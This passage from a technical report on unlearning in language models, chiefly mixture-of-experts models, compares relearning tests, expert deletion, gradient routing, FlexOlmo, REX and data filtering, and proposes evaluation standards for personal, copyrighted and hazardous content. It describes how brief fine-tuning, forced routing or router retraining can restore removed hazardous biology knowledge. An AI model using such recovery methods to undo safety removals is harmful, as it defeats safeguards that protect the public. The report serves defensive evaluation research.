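Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, targeted removal with WAGLE, a method that updates only the most influential weights. After 50 requests, forget accuracy was 37.8%, and training on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. In a second run at a higher learning rate, training on unrelated text raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. However, the removal also lowered retain accuracy, by 10 points in the first run and 14 in the second. Both runs used only the slower kinds of relearning data, whereas in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

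They also looked for a warning sign that needs no retraining. Their mean PCA distance measures how far a model's average activations have moved along the original model's two main directions of variation. After gradient ascent, it was about 12 in the run where the knowledge later recovered and 133 in the one where it did not. But it was also about 12 in the first WAGLE run, which recovered little. The relearning data differed, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but nobody can yet use the measure to set a safe threshold.

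#### Relearning from a small part of the forget set

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, used a better split, retraining unlearned models on 10% or 30% of the forget set and testing them on the rest. They separately tested harmless fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following set. They tried three learning rates for each test and reported the highest score during training, averaged over three runs.

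The next table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2, with all scores as percentages. The questions about celebrities have three options, and their scores are accuracies. The questions about fictitious authors need written answers, and their scores measure how much of the correct wording the model reproduces. SSIUU is Yang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Celebrities, after 10% of forget set | Celebrities, after harmless data | Authors, unlearned | Authors, after 10% of forget set | Authors, after harmless data |
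|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 48.7 | 23.4 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 | 19.3 | 45.4 | 21.0 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 88.0 | 20.3 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 31.8 | 21.1 |

The celebrity scores start at 0% because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that the unlearned model answered wrongly. A model that then guessed at random would rise to 33% without recovering any knowledge. The score of 68.4% after gradient ascent is well above that, but the test sets seem to have been very small. Many of the scores match fractions such as 13/19 and 1/21, which suggests about 20 questions per test and a standard error of about 11 points near 50%. If so, the scores of 48.1% and 52.6% are less than two standard errors above guessing.

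The result for RMU on fictitious authors is the strongest evidence in either paper. The model scored 90.4% before unlearning and 14.0% after. Retraining it on a tenth of the forget set raised its score on the remaining questions to 88.0%. The retraining questions may have helped somewhat with style, or with facts about the same authors, but that is unlikely to explain an almost complete recovery.

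The scores of 45% to 49% are harder to interpret. Answers often repeat words from the question, so a model that had never been trained on these authors might score well once it had learned the style of the answers. The main results of both papers lack a control model that was never trained on the forget set, and such a control would matter most for these scores.

Fine-tuning on harmless data recovered much less. On the questions about authors, it added 2 to 6 points for the methods in the table, and the scores ended close to 19.7%, the level for answers paired with the wrong questions. On the questions about celebrities, no Llama model scored above guessing. The clear exception was Qwen-2.5, also with 3 billion parameters, which reached 63.6% after gradient ascent and then fine-tuning on harmless data. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found such recovery. Accidental recovery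 is therefore possible, but these experiments do not show that it is common.

#### How a model can hide an answer

To see what unlearning had changed, Yang and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. The product is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it suppresses it. Real erasure should shrink the positive values, but most methods mainly made the negative values more negative, as if they had added neurons to suppress an answer that other neurons still supported. Retraining can then restore the answer by disrupting the suppressing neurons.

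SSIUU is gradient difference with an added penalty on changes in the negative values. It gave the lowest recovery in five of the six Llama tests, including those that retrained on 30% of the forget set. With Qwen-2.5, accuracy still rose to 29.4% after retraining on 30% of the forget set, though that is below the accuracy expected from guessing. The correlation between the neurons' values before and after retraining was 0.99 with SSIUU and 0.73 with gradient ascent. This fits the explanation, but a model that changes less during retraining would show both a high correlation and low recovery, whatever the cause.

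### What applies to MoE models

A limited search found no published test of whether further training restores knowledge removed from an MoE model. Zhu and colleagues tested forced routing and prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. Xie and colleagues did not retrain their models after unlearning in their main experiments.

Some of the dense-model findings should carry over to MoE models, which use the same unlearning losses and also have attention layers. In Llama-3.2, the suppressing neurons appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which tokens draw on which others. Unlearning could suppress an answer there in an MoE model without changing the routing. Experiments on either architecture need a control.

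The idea that MoE models recover removed knowledge more easily than dense ones is conjecture. Ordinary fine-tuning can change routing considerably, so it might by chance send forget-set text back to experts that still hold the answers. But relearning cannot improve a displaced expert until the router selects it again, which could make recovery slower than in a dense model.

#### Recovery through the routers alone

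If the old experts are intact, changing only the routers may be enough to restore access to them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the routers hold about 12.6 million of the 30 billion parameters.

The toy layer from the beginning of the report shows how this could work. Suppose unlearning has lowered expert 2's score to 0.85, so that expert 3, at 0.9, has replaced it and the output has dropped to 0.5. Relearning pushes the output back up. Because expert 3 returns −10, training lowers its score, and after a drop of just over 0.05 the layer selects expert 2 again. The output is then 5.4, close to the original 5.6, and no expert weight has changed.

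Recovery takes longer if unlearning lowered expert 2's score further. At a score of −2, expert 2 ranks below expert 4, which scores −1, so lowering expert 3's score brings in expert 4 instead. The gradient does not indicate that expert 2 would be better. Recovery through the routers should therefore be slower where selection margins are wider.

Existing experiments give mixed evidence on whether training only the routers would bring the knowledge back. The router-only runs of Zhuang and colleagues show that a change to the routers can be enough, but not that training on a few examples would find that change. Other unlearning runs also change the experts and attention. Forced routing after RMU raised accuracy by only 11 points, which suggests that returning to the original expert selections alone restores at most part of the knowledge. Router training could do better than forced routing, since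 it can adjust the weights given to the selected experts and find selections the original model never used.

### A test with fictitious authors

Invented authors suit this test because no pretraining text mentions them and recovering facts about them harms nobody. The design below uses 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each.

1. Fine-tune one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B on all 200 authors. Fine-tune a second copy on only 180 of them for the same number of steps, as the control.
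2. Unlearn the other 20 authors from the first copy. Unlearn a different 20 from the control, so that both models suffer similar general damage.
3. Train both models briefly on questions about 2 of the 20 forgotten authors, and test them on the other 18.
4. Repeat step 3 from the same starting weights, training only the routers, only the experts, only attention, and then everything.
5. At regular intervals, record each model's accuracy and how far its selected experts overlap with those used before unlearning.

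Splitting the data by author matters because one invented author's birthplace can't be inferred from another's. The control can learn the style of the answers from the training questions but not the missing facts, so any gain in the unlearned model beyond the control's is recovered knowledge.

| Weights that restore more than in the control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Routers alone, nearly as much as everything | The experts still hold the facts, and routing had hidden them |
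| Experts alone, but not routers alone | Traces survive, but the experts themselves have to change before the model can use them |
| Attention alone | Changes outside the experts had suppressed the answers |
| Only everything together | Traces survive, and several parts of the model block them |
| None | No recovery with this data and amount of training |

The overlap in selected experts helps check the first explanation. If accuracy returns but the routers do not select the original experts again, the model is using other experts to produce the answer.

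Another copy of the model, with only its routers trained during unlearning, would show whether the test can detect hidden knowledge at all. Its experts are unchanged, so they still hold whatever they held before. If retraining the routers doesn't restore the facts in this copy, failure to restore them in the other models is only weak evidence that their experts have lost the knowledge.

The control needs a separate run in every condition, including the one where only the routers are trained. The routers are small, but they probably have enough parameters to learn from the new data, as Liu and colleagues' adapters did.

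Each condition also needs its own learning rate, tuned on authors not used in the test, because a rate that barely changes an expert could disrupt a router. Fine-tuning a large MoE model can be unstable, so short pilot runs are worthwhile.

The number format can also affect the result. Zhu and colleagues ran unlearning with weights in an 8-bit format whose neighbouring values usually differ by at least 6%. At their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, one typical step changes a weight of 0.02 by about 0.15%. Without a more precise copy of the router weights, rounding would cancel such steps, and further training of the routers would seem to recover nothing.

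With 18 authors, the test has 360 questions. The standard error is about 2.6 points for a score near 50% and about 3.7 points for the difference between two models. The true errors are larger because questions about the same author are related, so the experiment needs several runs with different authors. Repeating it with 1,000 harmless instruction examples in step 3 would also measure how much knowledge returns by accident.

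The result would apply most directly to facts learned in fine-tuning. A model may store facts more widely if they appeared many times in pretraining, so successfully removing knowledge about invented authors would not guarantee success with knowledge about a famous person.

### What a removal has to withstand

How strict a test needs to be depends on what was removed and who can change the model. If a provider hosts the model, users can send prompts but cannot choose experts or alter weights. The provider's own updates can still bring knowledge back by accident, and so can customers' fine-tuning if the provider sells it. With a downloadable model, anyone can inspect the experts, replace the routers or train further, and the developer cannot recall copies. Many users also compress models to lower precision, which Xu and colleagues list among the changes that can bring back forgotten behaviour.

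#### Personal data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression. The article does not say how it applies to model weights.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed part of that question in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or obtain such data through queries, is insignificant. Regulators should judge this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

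The opinion does not prescribe a relearning test, but brief further training of a downloadable model is cheap enough that a regulator could plausibly count it among those means. Outsiders can do less with a hosted model, but the provider still holds the weights, and its own means count too. A provider that has only hidden the data therefore cannot assume that the data have been erased.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data may be personal for one holder but not another, depending on whether each can identify the people concerned. This could help someone who receives a model but cannot identify anyone from it, though it would be less helpful to a developer who knows whose data went into the model.

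A relearning test for personal data should train on other people's data. Someone who trains a model on a person's address already has the address, so the privacy risk lies in facts that the relearning data did not contain. Evaluators should also be wary of membership inference, which uses a model's probabilities to infer whether a text was in its training data. In one ruined model from Xu and colleagues, relearning raised the membership inference score from 26.1 to 74.5, above the original model's 70.8, while forget accuracy was only 2.1%.

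#### Copyrighted text

Copyright protects wording more than facts, so the main question is whether a model can reproduce passages. A summary of a novel's plot usually matters less than a page of its text.

In November 2025, two first-instance courts disagreed about whether a model's weights can count as a copy. A Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in a model were reproductions under copyright law. The High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the works. Under the Munich court's reasoning, blocking certain outputs might not be enough if the weights still contain the text.

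An evaluator can train the unlearned model and the control on half of a book's chapters, then compare how closely each model's continuations of passages from the other half match the original text. If the unlearned model's continuations match more closely, it probably still retains the text.

#### Hazardous knowledge

A relearning test measures how much effort the removal adds for someone who wants to misuse the model. A host can combine unlearning with access rules and monitoring, and can test customers' fine-tuned versions before running them. A downloadable model is protected only by its weights, so it needs the strictest test, with more training and with part of the forget set in the training data. A model trained on filtered data can serve as the control.

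The table sets out suggested standards. They go further than anything Article 17 or the Board's opinion spells out.

| Content | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Prompts reveal nothing about the person, and the provider has checked whether its own staff could extract the data | Training on other people's data reveals no more than it does in the control |
| Copyrighted text | Prompts that quote a passage do not make the model continue it word for word | After training on other parts of the work, the model continues passages no better than the control |
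| Hazardous knowledge | Prompt tests find no recovery, in the original or in customers' fine-tuned versions | Accuracy returns no faster than in the control, even with part of the forget set in the training data |

A hosted model needs retesting after every update to its weights, because fine-tuning on harmless data can restore the removed knowledge. For a downloadable model, the developer has to run these tests before release, including fine-tuning on ordinary tasks that users are likely to choose.

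## Deleting experts, or training a model so that they can be deleted

Unlearned experts stay in the model, so later training can put them back to use. Deletion prevents this. If an expert holds the concept and the model's task doesn't need that expert, a developer can delete the expert's weights and its row in the router. Neither forced routing nor a retrained router can then reach it.

Unlike unlearning, deleting an expert works no matter how rarely the router selects it, so deletion is most attractive for experts that the router has stopped using because of fine-tuning.

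### What deletion removes and what it leaves

Deleting an expert guarantees only that its own weights are gone. Other experts, including shared ones, and the attention layers may hold the same concept. The deleted expert's tokens also go to the next-ranked expert.

In the toy layer from the beginning of the report, experts 1 and 2 process the token and the layer returns 5.6. If a developer deletes expert 2, the router selects expert 3 instead and gives it a weight of 0.25. Whether the answer changes depends on what expert 3 returns.

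| Expert 3 returns | The layer returns | Likely effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| −10, very unlike expert 2 | 0.5 | The model gets it wrong |
| 9, almost the same as expert 2 | 5.2 | The model still gets it right |

Li and Liu's UMoE creates near copies of experts before fine-tuning, so deleting one copy could leave a concept available through the other.

A wrong answer after deletion doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, either. In the first row, the output drops mainly because expert 3 returns −10, and further training could correct that without restoring expert 2. If another part of the model still holds the fact, the correct answer may then return, so a model with deleted experts also needs a relearning test.

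### What pruning experiments show

Most evidence on deletion comes from expert pruning, which removes experts so that a model fits in less memory. Researchers who prune experts want the model to lose as little as possible, the opposite of what someone removing a concept wants, but their results show which abilities the model loses.

Pruning methods that give similar coding scores can differ in how much general knowledge they remove. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* compares two ways of removing a quarter of the expert weights from GLM-4.7-Flash. REAP, a widely used pruning method, deletes whole experts, while the paper's own method deletes individual neurons inside the experts. The two pruned models' scores on two coding tests differed by at most 1.2 points. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, however, the model with whole experts deleted scored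 61.6% and the one with neurons deleted scored 69.4%. On the Chinese test CMMLU, the scores were 55.4% and 68.1%.

The router's selection frequency is a poor guide to which experts can be deleted safely. In *REAP the Experts* (2025), Kimi-K2-Instruct averaged 62.4% on coding tests after losing half its experts by REAP's criterion, which combines the router's weight with the size of the expert's output. When the researchers instead deleted the experts the router selected least often, the average was 5.6%.

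Deleting even a few experts can badly damage a model. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting three particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, out of 6,144, gave a perplexity of 59.9 on Wikipedia text, compared with 8.7 after deleting three others. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Without the three critical experts, the model also repeated itself and lost its ability to reason. If one of these experts scored highly on a forget set, deleting it would make the model fail on everything else as well as the forget set.

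Models differ in how much deletion they tolerate. *SHAPE* (2026) finds that average performance holds up well after pruning 20% of experts, but that DeepSeek-V2-Lite degrades sooner than the other models it tests. *Dropping Experts, Recombining Neurons* (2025) reports that the experts of an earlier DeepSeek model show little similarity to each other, which it links to greater vulnerability to pruning. Deleting experts that duplicate each other does little harm but probably leaves the concept in the model, while deleting more distinct experts removes more of the concept along with more of the model's other knowledge and abilities.

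The pruning method in the second of these papers moves neurons from the dropped experts into the remaining ones. This preserves performance, but when the goal is to remove a concept, it could preserve that concept as well.

Training after deletion can repair some of the damage. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) cut a 122-billion-parameter reasoning model from 256 experts per layer to 64. On coding problems, the pruned model repeated the same text until it ran out of tokens. The repair adds small trained corrections to the remaining experts, and one version also restores two deleted experts. *Exploiting the Experts* (Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and colleagues, 2025) also describes a trade-off between what pruning loses and what fine-tuning recovers. Both papers study task ability, so they don't show whether fine-tuning also brings back facts.

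### Very many small experts

Deletion would be more precise if each expert held a single concept. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, tried to get closer to this by training models with 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing so many experts separately would take too much memory, so Monet assembles each one from two halves. In one version, expert (i, j) computes

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

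where U_i and b_i belong to the first half, V_j and c_j to the second, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. With 512 of each half, there are 512 × 512 possible pairs.

Deletion gives a weaker guarantee in this design than it normally does. Deleting expert (i, j) blocks one pairing but removes no weights, because each half is also part of 511 other experts. Anyone who has the weights could allow the pairing again.

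Park and colleagues assigned an expert to one of 14 academic subjects if the router favoured it at least twice as strongly on that subject as on any other. They then removed one subject's experts at a time. Accuracy on MMLU questions in that subject fell by 0.4 to 5.5 points, and by 2.7 on average. Accuracy in the other subjects never changed by more than 2.4 points.

The removal was selective but far from complete. Monet models with 1.4 billion parameters score about 34% or 35% on MMLU, only 9 or 10 points above guessing, so an average fall of 2.7 points is less than a third of the drop that would bring the model down to guessing.

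Results were stronger for programming languages. Park and colleagues measured the share of problems that a code model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Removing the experts for one language lowered that share by 9 to 31 points in that language and by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points in the other five. They also removed a model's experts linked to toxic text, 4.1% of the model's total. The model then continued toxic prompts with toxic text in 77% of cases, down from 93%, and its average score on general tests did not change.

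By the same rule, no experts in OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model, counted as specialised, which is relevant to the dispute over what experts specialise in. Park and colleagues instead removed the experts that each subject activated most. Removing the biology experts lowered biology accuracy by 1.7 points, while removing the chemistry experts lowered it by 6.7. Deleting experts by subject therefore seems to work poorly in an ordinary MoE model.

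The better of Monet's two designs averaged only 0.6 to 1.7 points below dense models of similar size trained on the same amount of text. But these were small models, and the tests measured accuracy immediately after removal, not after further training.

### One expert for each dataset

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, give each dataset its own expert, with its own separate weights. Building the model takes three steps.

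1. The developer trains a dense model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each data owner copies the feed-forward networks of this model to make a new expert. The owner trains the copy and its router row on private data, and freezes everything else.
3. The developer combines the public model and the new experts into one MoE model.

To withdraw a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and that expert's row in the router. The developer never trained attention or the other shared weights on the private data, so none of the remaining weights have been trained on it, which no unlearning method can guarantee.

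An optional last step trains all the router rows together on public documents chosen because they resemble the private ones. The step doesn't train on private text, but it slightly weakens the guarantee because the private text influences which public documents are chosen. Skipping the step lowered the average score of the full model from 52.4 to 51.3.

Freezing the common weights is essential for perfect unlearning. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) instead merges separately trained models and averages their common weights. If three models contribute equally, a third of each averaged weight comes from the model a developer later wants to withdraw. The paper therefore recommends keeping the full average only where perfect unlearning is unnecessary.

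FlexOlmo's guarantee applies to a dataset, though, not to a topic. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles and did about as well as before on unrelated tests. But the public model, which had trained without the news dataset, already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model, so most of that ability came from other data. A fact from a news article may also appear in a Reddit post or on a public web page, in which case deleting the news expert would not remove it. To remove a concept, someone would first have to sort the training data by concept.

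An expert can also leak its training data until someone deletes the expert. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and had them continue each one ten times. FlexOlmo with its maths expert closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for a dense model trained on them and 0.1% for the public model. For sensitive data, they recommend differentially private training, which formally limits what a model can reveal about any one document.

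The measured loss in ability depends on which models are compared. The next table gives average scores on 24 tests for a version with public text and three other datasets.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary MoE trained on everything together, same compute but half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary MoE trained on everything together, same data but twice the compute | 51.5 |

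Separate training did slightly better for the same compute. If a developer had enough compute to train one model on all the data, keeping the datasets apart would lower the score by 3.7 points.

### Directing what each part learns

Labeling documents by topic, such as virology, is less reliable than labeling them by owner, because data owners know which documents are theirs. In a dataset of billions of documents, some that are relevant to the topic will always lack a label.

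Gradient routing is designed to work despite such gaps. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) set aside a small region of the network for the unwanted topic. When the model trains on text labelled as being about that topic, a mask blocks the gradient outside the region, so mainly that region learns from the text. After training, the developer deletes the region.

The test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the total. When some of these stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more knowledge of the topic than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data did.

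They also tried a design closer to an MoE model, in which one expert processed the labelled forest stories and another processed everything else. Deleting the forest expert worked only when every forest story had a label. When some were unlabelled, those stories went to the other expert, which learned about forests from them. Any scheme that keeps experts strictly apart could have the same problem.

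Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to an effect they call absorption. Under gradient routing, the chosen region contributes to every prediction. Once it has learned about forests, it also improves predictions on unlabelled forest stories, so less error remains for the rest of the network to learn from. An expert that doesn't process the unlabelled stories can't reduce that error.

Their results were weaker in a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, where they used only 20 virology-related words as labels. Deleting the region raised the prediction loss on general text even more than on biology papers, so they fine-tuned the model briefly to repair it. After retraining on two biology documents, the loss was 0.182 above its original level on biology papers and 0.032 above it on general text. These figures correspond to perplexities about 20% and 3% higher. The difference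 is small, and the model could still predict most of the biology text.

#### What leaks when labels are missing

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and measured how much of the knowledge meant for deletion still leaks into the common weights. Text labelled "forget" updates only the reserved weights. On text labelled "retain", the model runs with those weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights as usual.

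One experiment trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leak was about 0.7%. With filtering, the leak would be 100% by definition, since a model learns normally from any text the filter misses. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but a model with 30 billion is far larger than any of these.

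Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much training each model needed to reach the biology performance of an unfiltered model.

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
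|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

Most of the knowledge was still easy to recover after RMU. The other three methods gave similar results, and the small advantage over the weak filter may come partly from a weaker model overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared models with equal general ability, the later stages of relearning were much the same as after weak filtering.

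Gradient masking kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the strict filter and removed more knowledge of biology than either filter. The resulting model did about as well on general text as an unfiltered model trained with 5% less compute. All these models were dense. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops the same idea to give different users access to different capabilities. *EMO* (2026) trains an MoE model whose experts form groups by subject, and suggests switching off the groups for gambling or adult content in products for children.

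### Moving knowledge into new experts

Designs such as FlexOlmo and gradient routing have to be in place when the model learns the unwanted material. REX, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapts gradient masking to an MoE model that has already learned that material.

REX finds the experts that the router selects more often on hazardous text than on general text. It adds copies of them to the model and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text cannot use the new experts and updates only the old ones. Two extra losses train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep other text away from them. The developer then deletes the new experts.

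The attention weights and shared experts stay frozen throughout, so they retain whatever knowledge of the topic they had. The original experts also retain some, so REX still needs a light run of RMU at the end.

On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 points, while MMLU accuracy changed by less than 3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised biology accuracy from 32.4% to 42.8%. The accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

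However, the two models did not go through the same test. For REX, the developer puts the removable experts back before fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards, so they can learn hazardous knowledge that other parts of the model would otherwise learn. The result is encouraging for a developer who wants to keep training a model before release, but the test doesn't measure how the public version would respond if someone downloaded it and fine-tuned it without those experts.

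O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A model could therefore rise from 32.4% to 42.8% by learning to favor longer answers, without recovering any biology.

### Filtering the data before training

Filtering leaves the unwanted text out of the training data, so the model has no suppressed knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested it by training dense models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of terms associated with biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version added a classifier in the final training stage, which kept about half of the documents the list had flagged. Filtering took less than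 1% of the compute used for training.

The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated ability. On threat-related biology, they scored about as well as guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. They still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles had no effect on them, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how a trained model internally processes harmful text.

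Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage before the question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination the researchers tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

Filtering also discards useful text. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the target documents, only 44% of what it flags belongs to the target. The rest is harmless, and much of it is presumably ordinary biology.

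None of this helps with a model already trained on the material. Changing the dataset afterwards does not change the weights, so the developer would have to repeat the whole training run. Filtering the data for a later fine-tuning run stops the model from learning more of the material in that run, but it does not remove what the model learned in pretraining.

### Choosing between them

A developer with a finished model has to start with unlearning. Deleting ordinary experts as well makes sense if switching them off together and testing the model shows that they hold the concept and can be removed without harm. If the weights will be public, REX is the more promising form of deletion, but the public version, with its removable experts deleted, should first pass a relearning test. If it fails and the material is dangerous enough, the remaining options are to keep the weights private or train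 again on filtered data.

Before fine-tuning, a developer who expects to withdraw some data later can freeze the existing model and train a separate expert (as in FlexOlmo) or adapter on that data. Deleting the expert or adapter then removes everything the data added. This is much easier than any method for removing the data once it has spread through the model.

For a model that hasn't been trained yet, filtering has the best evidence, because O'Brien and colleagues tested it on larger models and with much longer relearning than anyone has used for gradient masking. Separable training is worth the extra effort if some users need the full model, or if the labels are too unreliable for filtering.

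| State of the model | Hosted by the provider | Weights to be released |
|---|---|---|
| Already contains the concept | Unlearning, plus deletion of experts that tests show to be dispensable | REX, followed by a relearning test on the public version |
| Pretrained, but not yet fine-tuned on the sensitive data | A separate expert or adapter for that data, which the provider can switch off | The same, deleted before release, or no training on that data at all |
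| Not yet trained | Separable training if some users need the full model, otherwise filtering | Filtering, or gradient masking with the reserved weights deleted before release if labels are unreliable |
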